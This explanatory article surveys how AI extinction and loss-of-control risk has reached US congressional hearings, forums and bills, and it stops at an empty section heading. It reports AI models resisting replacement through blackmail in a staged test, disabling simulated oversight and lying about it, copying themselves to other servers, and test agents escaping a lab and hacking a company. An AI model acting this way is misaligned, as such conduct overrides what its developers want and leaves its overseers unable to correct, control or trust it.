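# AI existential risk in legislative hearings, government commissions and international summits

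## What is existential risk from AI, and what powers do hearings, commissions and summits have?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists had argued about it for decades, but governments paid little attention until 2023. Since then, researchers, company executives and their critics have debated the danger before committees of the US Congress and other legislatures, in government-appointed expert commissions, and at a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. These forums have very different powers, and the people who speak in them often use the same word for different dangers.

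### The kinds of risk

Existential risk includes both human extinction and a permanent loss that people survive. For example, if AI systems came to run the economy and the armed forces, and people could never regain control of them, the outcome would count as existential even if everyone were still alive.

Catastrophic risk means harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, that falls short of extinction. Laws and summit texts use this term more often, but it has no agreed cut-off. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, defines it as the death of more than a tenth of people within five years, or roughly 800 million today. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus could kill that many people and leave most of humanity alive.

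A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) identified these models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold at the time of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Frontier risks are the severe risks people attribute to such models: help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control. In 2025, for example, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

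Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. One example would be a system that copied itself to computers its developer could not reach and kept running there. So far only laboratory versions of this exist. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own code to new servers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes the case of people who deliberately release a highly autonomous system. Loss of control is different from extinction, though speakers often conflate the two. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even an irreversible loss of control may not kill everyone and could instead lead to an outcome such as a world in which humans are marginal.

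Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance, sexual deepfakes and damage to workers. For example, a man might use an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a colleague and then post it. Researchers have documented many such cases but have little systematic data on how common they are.

### What each venue can do

| | Legislative hearing | Government commission | International summit |
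|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes it | A committee of the legislature | A government or legislature, by order or statute | A host government, sometimes with a co-host |
| Whom it can compel to appear | In the US Congress, most people and companies, by subpoena; powers elsewhere vary | Usually nobody, unless a statute grants the power | Nobody |
| What it produces | A public record of testimony, sometimes a report | A report with recommendations | A declaration, sometimes with company pledges beside it |
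| What binds anyone afterwards | Nothing, until the legislature passes a law | Nothing, until a government or legislature acts on the report | Nothing in law; a broken promise costs reputation |

A subpoena is a formal order to testify or hand over documents. Most witnesses before Congress come by invitation, and committees keep subpoenas in reserve. Aftergood (2019), in *Enforcing Compliance with Congressional Subpoenas*, quotes advice from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff, that subpoenas are for cases where negotiation over information has failed. Congress can hold people who defy a subpoena in contempt. It once enforced its subpoenas by itself. In 1857 it made refusal a crime, and the Congressional Research Service explains that under the present statute anyone who "willfully" ignores a valid subpoena commits a misdemeanour. Garvey (2017), in *Congress's Contempt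 Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*, notes that Congress has recently used contempt mostly against people who refuse to comply with subpoenas. The main weakness is that federal prosecutors, who answer to the president, decide whether to bring the case.

A committee can also put a witness under oath. A witness who then knowingly lies about something that matters to the inquiry commits perjury, and a separate federal law punishes deliberate false statements to a congressional investigation even without an oath. Both rules are much less useful against forecasts than against false statements of fact, and testimony about extinction consists largely of forecasts. An executive could be prosecuted for swearing that the company's tests found nothing while knowing that they had found something, but not merely for swearing that the risk is small and turning out to be wrong.

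Commissions usually invite people to give evidence rather than compel them, although Congress gave subpoena power to the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Summits rely entirely on voluntary cooperation, but they can still start new work. The *International AI Safety Report* exists because the governments at Bletchley asked for it.

Hearings, commissions and summits do not make law. A binding law is a rule that a court or regulator can enforce with fines, orders or prison. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such. In June 2026, for example, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A company that ignored such an order would break the law. In September, the chiefs of six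 technology companies signed an accord with President Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord rests largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits. A signatory that skipped its audits would break its promise but not the law.

Promises sometimes become legal duties. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities the companies test for and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues observe that a small number of jurisdictions have begun to make such practices legal requirements.

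### Why advocates choose where to press an issue

Political scientists call an institution a policy venue if it has the standing to take up an issue and make or shape decisions on it. The idea owes much to *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1993). An issue often changes its meaning when it moves to another institution, because institutions differ in their expertise, habits and ideas of what counts as a problem. For example, an agriculture committee treats tobacco as a crop, while a health agency treats it as a cause of cancer. Advocates who are losing in one venue therefore have good reason to try another.

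A single official can sometimes set off a large policy change. In later work, Baumgartner and Jones trace most of the action behind the US tobacco settlement to the legal theories of Mississippi's attorney general, which others then copied. The industry paid hundreds of billions of dollars and gave up its billboards. But *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) describes politics as mostly stable, with only an occasional large departure from the past.

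AI issues can easily move between policy areas. If officials treat a model that can break into computer networks as a safety question, they will ask whether the developer can keep it under control, and may want tests before release. If they treat it as a security question, they will ask who else has the model or could steal it. Trade officials can restrict the sale of the chips that such models need, or cut off foreign customers. A labour committee will want to know what will happen to programmers.

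Governments have often acted on AI through security and trade policy. Belfield attributed the 2023 and 2024 rules on frontier models to national security concerns, above all the fear that the models would help people make cyber-weapons and biological weapons, and his own proposals used access to advanced chips as leverage. The directive of June 2026 took the form of an export control. In December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, over concerns that powerful chips could have reached China. Such a hearing can easily leave out extinction. Extinction is also missing from the aims that AP lists for the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which are to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use the technology. By December, senators had not yet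 decided whether to create a new committee for AI. A committee with its own staff and remit would have a large influence on which of these concerns shape AI policy.

### How extinction risk reached official venues

Two public texts brought the subject to officials' attention in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The signatories' concerns ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation. Their other requests included dedicated regulators, tracking of large stores of computing power and liability for harm. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures,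 but no leading developer announced a pause.

The second text, published on 30 May 2023, was one sentence long. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records that the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, though *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers' own announcement, notes the absence of Meta. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, in which the organisers said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help. Its brevity made the statement easy to sign, but it contained no policy.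 Sam Altman of OpenAI had testified in the Senate for the first time earlier that month, and by November governments were discussing frontier risks at Bletchley.

Three years later, the warnings came from lower-ranking employees as well as company leaders. In July 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that many employees, including senior executives, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. The signatories saw "a real risk" that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, as quoted in 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. This warning concerns loss of control, so it does not show that every signatory believes AI could cause human extinction.

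Some of their colleagues went further in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (roughly, how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," though no survey of the companies' staff backs this up.

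Critics saw the warnings as marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a sale of shares that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Coxon replied, in an interview cited in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, that he had nothing more to gain from the valuation because he had left. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalled a former OpenAI engineer who in 2023 was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. Hype is a more plausible motive for a company's press office than for someone who has just resigned. Newport's point about failed predictions is harder to dismiss, although it casts more doubt on the predicted dates than on the danger.

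### How far experts disagree

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the risk ranging from below 0.01% to 99.9%, from the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy respectively. It warns that people mean different things by "doom". Amodei's often-quoted 25%, for instance, was his estimate of the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies.

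Surveys narrow the range a little. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer among 1,321 respondents was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up. Before the public event, held at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was about 50%. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are a poor sample of the wider population, and the same caution applies to witnesses at a hearing.

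Survey results depend as much on how the question is worded as on who is asked. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 question, and argued that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey that used an open question, asking researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first, at 11%. These results conflict less than the headlines suggested, because a researcher can think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about fraud, which is certain.

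Forecasts also vary with the size of the harm. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median was 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it progresses slowly. Part of the panel's disagreement was over whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one.

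LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, explained his reasons in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that animals want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that intelligence alone does not give them to AI, which never evolved in that way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks this misses the problem. He argued in his book *Human Compatible* the same year that even without a survival instinct, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not then finish its task. He told AP in 2026 that pursuing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, was "comparable to playing Russian roulette".

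The warning from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, is stronger evidence for existential risk because he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to end up safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He argues that if AI starts to speed up its own improvement, superintelligence may arrive before anyone has a robust way to align it, in which case he expects people to lose control permanently.

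Experiments so far give Russell's mechanism some support. Models that researchers told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The instruction largely prompted this behaviour, so the result is better evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do. Using evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems still lacked the capabilities for a real loss of control. They also set out the sceptics' other main argument, that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company. OpenAI could still shut them down, so this was not a loss of control in the sense above, but it weakens the case for relying on monitoring alone.

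## What has Congress been told about extinction risk?

Many of the people quoted above have also made their case in Congress. Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Russell all testified in 2023, and Senator Bernie Sanders invited Hinton to brief lawmakers in September 2026. They rarely gave members a probability of extinction. Between 2023 and 2026, the remedies witnesses asked for changed considerably, and so did what members meant by the risk of AI.

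### How a hearing runs

The chair of a committee or subcommittee calls a hearing and picks most of the witnesses. The ranking member, who leads the minority party on the committee, can normally pick at least one. Each witness submits a written statement and reads out a shorter version, usually in about five minutes. Members then take turns asking questions, each with a time limit. Senators had seven minutes each on 16 May 2023, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). House members usually get five. In June 2025 Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked a panel whether China, Russia or the United States could lose control of an advanced AI system. Her time had run out, so she had to ask for the answers in writing, according to the transcript in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

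Members of Congress can send witnesses written questions after a hearing. Four senators sent Altman questions after the May 2023 session, and his replies are in the hearing record, published in 2024. Members can also add outside material to the record, so a document's presence there does not show that any senator has read it. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired that hearing, added a report of more than 1,200 pages by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.

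The Judiciary Committee swears in its witnesses by custom. The transcript of the June 2025 hearing records no oath.

A roundtable is a looser discussion among members and guests. Any member can host a private briefing for colleagues, and nobody has to keep a transcript. The Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023 were closed to the press and public. The organisers published written statements from the participants, but the discussion was off the record.

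| Date | Session | Format | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Hearing | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Hearing | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
| September to December 2023 | Nine AI Insight Forums, Senate | Closed forums | Invited executives, researchers and campaigners |
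| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Hearing | Helen Toner, William Saunders, Margaret Mitchell, David Evan Harris |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Hearing | Altman and executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft |
| 25 June 2025 | House Select Committee on China | Hearing | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Mark Beall, Thomas Mahnken |
| April 2026 | House Oversight subcommittee | Roundtable | Robert Atkinson, Beall, Spencer Overton and others |
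| April 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders | Informal panel | Speakers included Chinese scientists |
| 16 September 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders | Private briefing | Announced: Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark, Ajeya Cotra |

The press often calls all of these events hearings. Sanders could not call a formal hearing in 2026 because he sat with the minority and chaired no committee, so his April panel was not one. Common Dreams described his September session as both a hearing and a briefing. Sanders called it a "private briefing" in his invitation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. The difference matters because a private briefing need not leave an official record of what experts told lawmakers.

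### Requests for licences in 2023

Altman first testified two weeks before he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Senator Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs and asked for his biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing AI systems, then said that Altman had not revealed his worst fear and that it was probably not unemployment. When Blumenthal gave him another chance, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction or give any probabilities in that answer.

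Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana raised the subject himself when he asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, on purpose or by accident, to kill everyone. He then asked each of them to name two or three rules they would make.

Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Outside experts would check the results. Marcus proposed a review like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. Developers would have to show that a system was safe before they gave it to 100 million people, and an agency could recall it afterwards. He also asked for more money for safety research.

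Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. She wanted companies to be required to disclose their training data and assess the impact of high-risk systems. She opposed creating a new agency. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina said he could not understand why, given that AI might be the most transformative technology ever. She later answered "Oh, absolutely" when Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised agency.

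The licence would not have applied to models that existed at the time. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that any scheme could cover such a vast technology, and Altman replied that he was thinking of systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed him for a threshold, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for small companies and open-source developers, which partly answers the suspicion that a market leader asks for licences to keep rivals out.

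Altman and Marcus also agreed that national rules would not be enough. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, and Marcus proposed a neutral AI safety research body similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading for regulation before. But Marcus said AGI was perhaps 50 years away, and most senators asked about more immediate concerns, such as fake election information, songwriters' copyright, local newspapers and children's safety.

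Blumenthal was much more direct when the subcommittee met again on 25 July. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's second *Oversight of A.I* transcript (2024), he tells the witnesses that they had described dangers up to "potentially even human extinction". He wanted a regulator that would also fund research into countermeasures, and he called the promises seven companies had just made at the White House "unspecific and unenforceable". He still ranked job losses among the worst nightmares.

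Amodei grouped the risks by how soon they would arise. Bias, privacy and misinformation came first, then the misuse of AI for science and engineering, and last the question of whether autonomous models "might threaten humanity". He focused on the second group. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The models of 2023 could fill in some of the steps that a person cannot find on Google or in textbooks, though unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of those steps within two or three years.

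That forecast included a date, so it can be checked. The safeguards that developers added in 2025 fit his timing, but being unable to rule out that AI could help novices is much weaker evidence than finding that it can supply every missing step.

His main proposal was that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release, including some run by outsiders and government experts. He also wanted the United States to secure its chip supply. He asked it to pay for research on testing as well, because developers could not yet find all of a model's bad behaviour before releasing it widely.

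Bengio spoke to the senators about loss of control. He said that he and other leading researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades. He was most worried that it could come in around five years, because that would leave too little time to prepare. He said governments could act on four things: who has access to a powerful system, whether it does what people intend, how capable it is, and how much it can affect in the world. He asked for licences that carry a duty to assess harm. Because no regulation would be perfect, he also asked for secure laboratories, overseen by several countries, to work on defences against rogue AI. He argued that total spending on safety should at least match what the world spends on making AI more capable.

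Russell asked, "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?" He used the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and regretted it, to explain how a system can do great damage by achieving a badly chosen goal. His example was social media algorithms, which had the goal of getting more clicks and learned to manipulate people. He said language models are worse in one respect, because nobody knows what goals they have picked up from imitating human writing.

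He supported licences and a national agency, and added four rules of his own. People would have a right to know whether they were dealing with a machine. No algorithm would be allowed to decide to kill a human being. Regulators would take systems that broke the rules off the market. A "kill switch" would have to shut a system down if it copied itself or broke into other computers. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers three years later, something that had sounded remote in 2023.

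The questions quickly moved to other subjects. Blumenthal first asked about threats to the 2024 election. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the ranking member, asked Amodei how much of Anthropic belonged to Google, and Amodei accepted press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10%. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a summary from Hawley's office, describes questions about the power of Big Tech over smaller firms, supply chains and the movement of jobs abroad. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "surprising amount" of the hearing as being about existential risk. Both accounts are fair, since the witnesses brought up extinction and control while Hawley was more worried about who would own the technology. The transcript lists only five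 senators as present.

### Closed forums and former insiders

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues ran the nine Insight Forums between September and December 2023. Senators mostly listened to the guests. The 6 December session was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio and Russell took part, along with staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, also took part. He considers extinction scenarios far-fetched and fears that rules to prevent them would stifle open-source development.

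Ng and Russell could argue the point face to face, an advantage over a hearing, where witnesses answer members' questions and rarely respond to each other. But without a transcript, nobody outside the room can tell which arguments held up when challenged, and critics objected to the forums being closed. The forums led to a Senate roadmap for AI policy in 2024.

In September 2024 Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from four people who had worked inside or helped to oversee leading AI companies. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that the companies were entirely serious about building AGI, and that people inside them thought it could at worst cause human extinction. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI's technical staff, thought AGI might arrive in as little as three years and said that nobody knew how to make sure it would be safe and under control. Margaret Mitchell,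 formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, gave more weight to present harms. Between them, the witnesses asked for whistleblower protection, more openness from developers and independent checks on their models, among other things.

Former employees are better witnesses to what goes on in a company than to how likely extinction is. Saunders also testified that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. An investigator could check that claim. Senators had no comparable way to test a forecast about AGI, and the three years Saunders mentioned had not passed by the end of 2026.

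### How the race with China changed the meaning of risk

Altman testified in the Senate again on 8 May 2025, at a Commerce Committee hearing on how the United States could win the AI race. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, had called the hearing, and the other witnesses came from companies that sell chips, computing power and software. Altman still said he favoured sensible regulation, but he now told the committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for the American lead.

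Altman gave up on prior approval at about the point when, by his own test, it would have started to matter. He had told Ossoff in 2023 that a licence should cover a model that could help create new biological agents, and in 2025 developers could no longer rule out help of a closely related kind. He could say that his two positions were compatible because in 2023 he had wanted licences only for models more capable than those of the time, but his own threshold makes that defence hard to accept.

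Anthropic's position softened too. Jack Clark, one of its founders, appeared before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. Ro Khanna of California asked him whether some high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory third-party checks. Clark thought it was too early to say. He said government and industry should first agree on the tests, ideally within a year, and only then consider whether voluntary testing was enough. Two years earlier, Amodei had also warned that the science of testing was immature, but he had still wanted to require every new model to pass tests before release.

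Clark nonetheless described the danger as close. He expected "truly transformative technology" by the end of 2026, and compared it to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He told the committee about an experiment in which Anthropic placed its model Claude in a fictional company and let it find out from emails that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to avoid being replaced by threatening to reveal the affair. Clark said models from every major lab had behaved similarly in such tests, but he stressed that the researchers had set up an extreme situation and had not seen the behaviour in the real world.

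Neal Dunn of Florida asked whether he should be worried. Clark told him no, because American companies do this research and publish it, whereas nobody would find out if Chinese models behaved the same way. Clark had said earlier, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." Publishing a result reveals a problem but does not solve it. Clark also used the blackmail experiment, which was evidence about American models, to support a conclusion about Chinese ones.

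Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, did something similar. He played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of rogue machines, then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and would use it to surveil and suppress Americans. The film shows machines that have escaped human control, while his warning was about AI under Beijing's control. These dangers need different remedies, because a larger American lead helps against Chinese misuse of AGI but does nothing by itself to stop AGI from escaping control. Krishnamoorthi did recognize both dangers, since he also wanted a bill requiring AGI, American or Chinese, to be safe before release.

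Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, drew the distinction most clearly. He told the committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for economic and military advantage and another towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such systems whoever built them. For the first race, he wanted tighter controls on chips and faster use of AI by the armed forces. For the second, he asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test whether people could lose control of models or use them as weapons. If uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, he said, the government should also open a narrow dialogue with China about limits that each side could verify.

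Few members distinguished between the two races. Ritchie Torres of New York described an arms race for superintelligence and said the first country to reach it would probably be the superpower of the century. If Beall was right about control, reaching superintelligence first could be as bad as losing the race.

Dusty Johnson of South Dakota asked whether safety would slow the country down. Clark answered that airbags and seat belts had helped to sell cars, and that he saw no trade-off so far. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, disagreed. He worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that could go wrong, and suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. He offered no evidence for that, and China had endorsed the Bletchley declaration on the risks of frontier AI two years earlier. Clark's comparison is not very strong either,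 because buyers can see whether a car has airbags but cannot easily compare the chance that two developers will lose control of a future system.

Nathaniel Moran of Texas got the most specific answer on loss of control, though even his question was about a red line that the Chinese must not cross. Beall put the line, for any developer, at the point where an AGI-level system could do AI research by itself and build its own successors. Clark agreed that this was a serious problem, since nobody would want a model that occasionally tries blackmail to design the next one.

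By 2025, the risk discussed in these hearings was often that of America falling behind. The witnesses of 2023 had mostly warned about what American companies' products might do and asked for rules on those companies. Two years later, Clark listed export controls first, then federal testing and faster use of AI in government. The two concerns can support each other. Amodei had argued in 2023 that controlling the supply chain would give America enough of a lead to impose strict standards on its own companies. But by June 2025, Congress was hearing much more about keeping the lead than about strict standards.

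### Why concern rose in 2026

In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", which AP reported "took a turn toward the existential". Eli Crane of Arizona asked the panel whether the AI race might amount to "engineering our own destruction". Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because people needed to know much more about how the models work. Beall again warned that the country could lose its edge. Overton, a law professor, said voters expected Congress, not companies, to protect them.

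Members had different worries. John McGuire of Virginia feared that a model would reach its own moral conclusion and refuse to let American forces kill. That is also a worry about control, although the remedy would be a more obedient model. Maxwell Frost of Florida had little faith in Congress and imagined disaster ten years later. Several members worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at breaking into computer systems.

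In July, OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had coordinated to get in. Witnesses had until then relied on forecasts and staged experiments, but members of Congress could now investigate an actual attack on a company. Hawley, who by this time chaired a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry and wrote to Altman. Blumenthal sent his own letter.

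Nothing in the attack showed that the systems had a goal of harming people, so the attack is evidence about loss of control much more than about extinction.

Coxon's resignation seems to have triggered the reaction in Congress more directly than the attack did. The attack was in July, while the rush of proposals came in September, the same week the Anthropic researcher warned that the companies were building systems they could not control. The Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times describes dozens of lawmakers from both parties with plans to regulate the most capable models. Khanna called for an agency like those for nuclear power and aviation. He also backed kill switches, which Russell had proposed in 2023 and President Trump had said he favoured. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session of Congress. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called for urgent talks with China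 on guardrails and testing, close to what Beall had recommended as a last resort.

Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the report, thought most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. That was probably true of most members of Congress. Congress had heard from Bengio and Russell three years earlier and from Saunders in 2024, but most members had not been in the room. Coxon's message went viral and reached people who would never read a hearing transcript.

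Some Republicans suspected a campaign. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profit groups that warn about extinction and also give to liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who leads a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. The groups have some ties to Anthropic staff, which is a fair reason to ask questions, but those ties are irrelevant to whether OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Cruz nevertheless called the danger "scary stuff" on television that week, and he hoped to make progress on a bill about nuclear and biological threats that Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was drafting.

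Sanders scheduled his briefing for 16 September. The three speakers he announced had all given stark warnings before. Common Dreams reports that Hinton estimates a 10 to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades. Cotra, a safety researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said in 2023 that there was roughly a 50% chance that AI would be making most of the important economic and social decisions by around 2040. Her figure is higher partly because AI could make most of those decisions without killing anyone. Tegmark, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter of 2023.

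Sanders and Greg Casar of Texas had already introduced a bill to ban AI that surpasses human cognition and to pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place. House Democrats were discussing a select committee on AI if they won the midterm elections, and some industry executives were preparing for a wave of hearings. The Wall Street Journal's reporters saw little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass the first federal law on AI models.

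## Have hearings in Congress led to law?

By 4 December 2026, three and a half years after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, Congress had passed no law on frontier risk. Several remedies that witnesses proposed appeared in bills, but those bills stalled in committee. Congress has shown that it can legislate on AI when the harm is familiar. A 2025 law made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

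### From licences to a roadmap

Altman's licensing proposal got as far as a framework for a law. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the hearings that summer, published it on 8 September 2023. It would have required companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body and get a licence from it, and would have made them liable for harm their models caused. The framework had no legislative text, so no committee could vote on it.

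The two senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Under it, the Department of Energy would run a testing programme for the most advanced systems. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would then recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The bill went to Cruz's Commerce Committee, so the Judiciary subcommittee that had held the 2023 hearings could not advance it.

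Schumer's Insight Forums were meant to lead to legislation. He had talked of passing a bipartisan package within a year, according to AP's *Tech titans give senators advice on AI in a closed-door forum*. The forums instead led to a 30-page roadmap in May 2024, which contained no legislative text and left the details to the committees, according to ABC News' *Senators unveil 'roadmap' for government-funded AI research, regulation*. "We always knew we would have to go to the committees," Schumer said.

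A forum in December 2023 was devoted to extinction, but the roadmap gave it only a small place in a long list of proposals. KIOS's *Bipartisan group of senators unveil plan to tackle artificial intelligence* (2024) lists more money for research, enforcement of existing laws against bias, help for displaced workers, action on deepfakes and, finally, a proposal to mitigate "potential long-term risk scenarios". The money drew most of the attention, though accounts differ on whether the recommended $32 billion was annual or a total over several years.

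Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame the secrecy of the forums for the failure of bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data, all of which had support from both parties. They argue that neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well enough to push for them. The two lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and had objected to the closed sessions in June 2023. Schumer said the bills failed because Republicans had walked away from negotiations. Secrecy can't be the main cause, because senators discussed AI licences in public in 2023, with a full transcript, and that idea stalled as well.

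### The main bills of 2026

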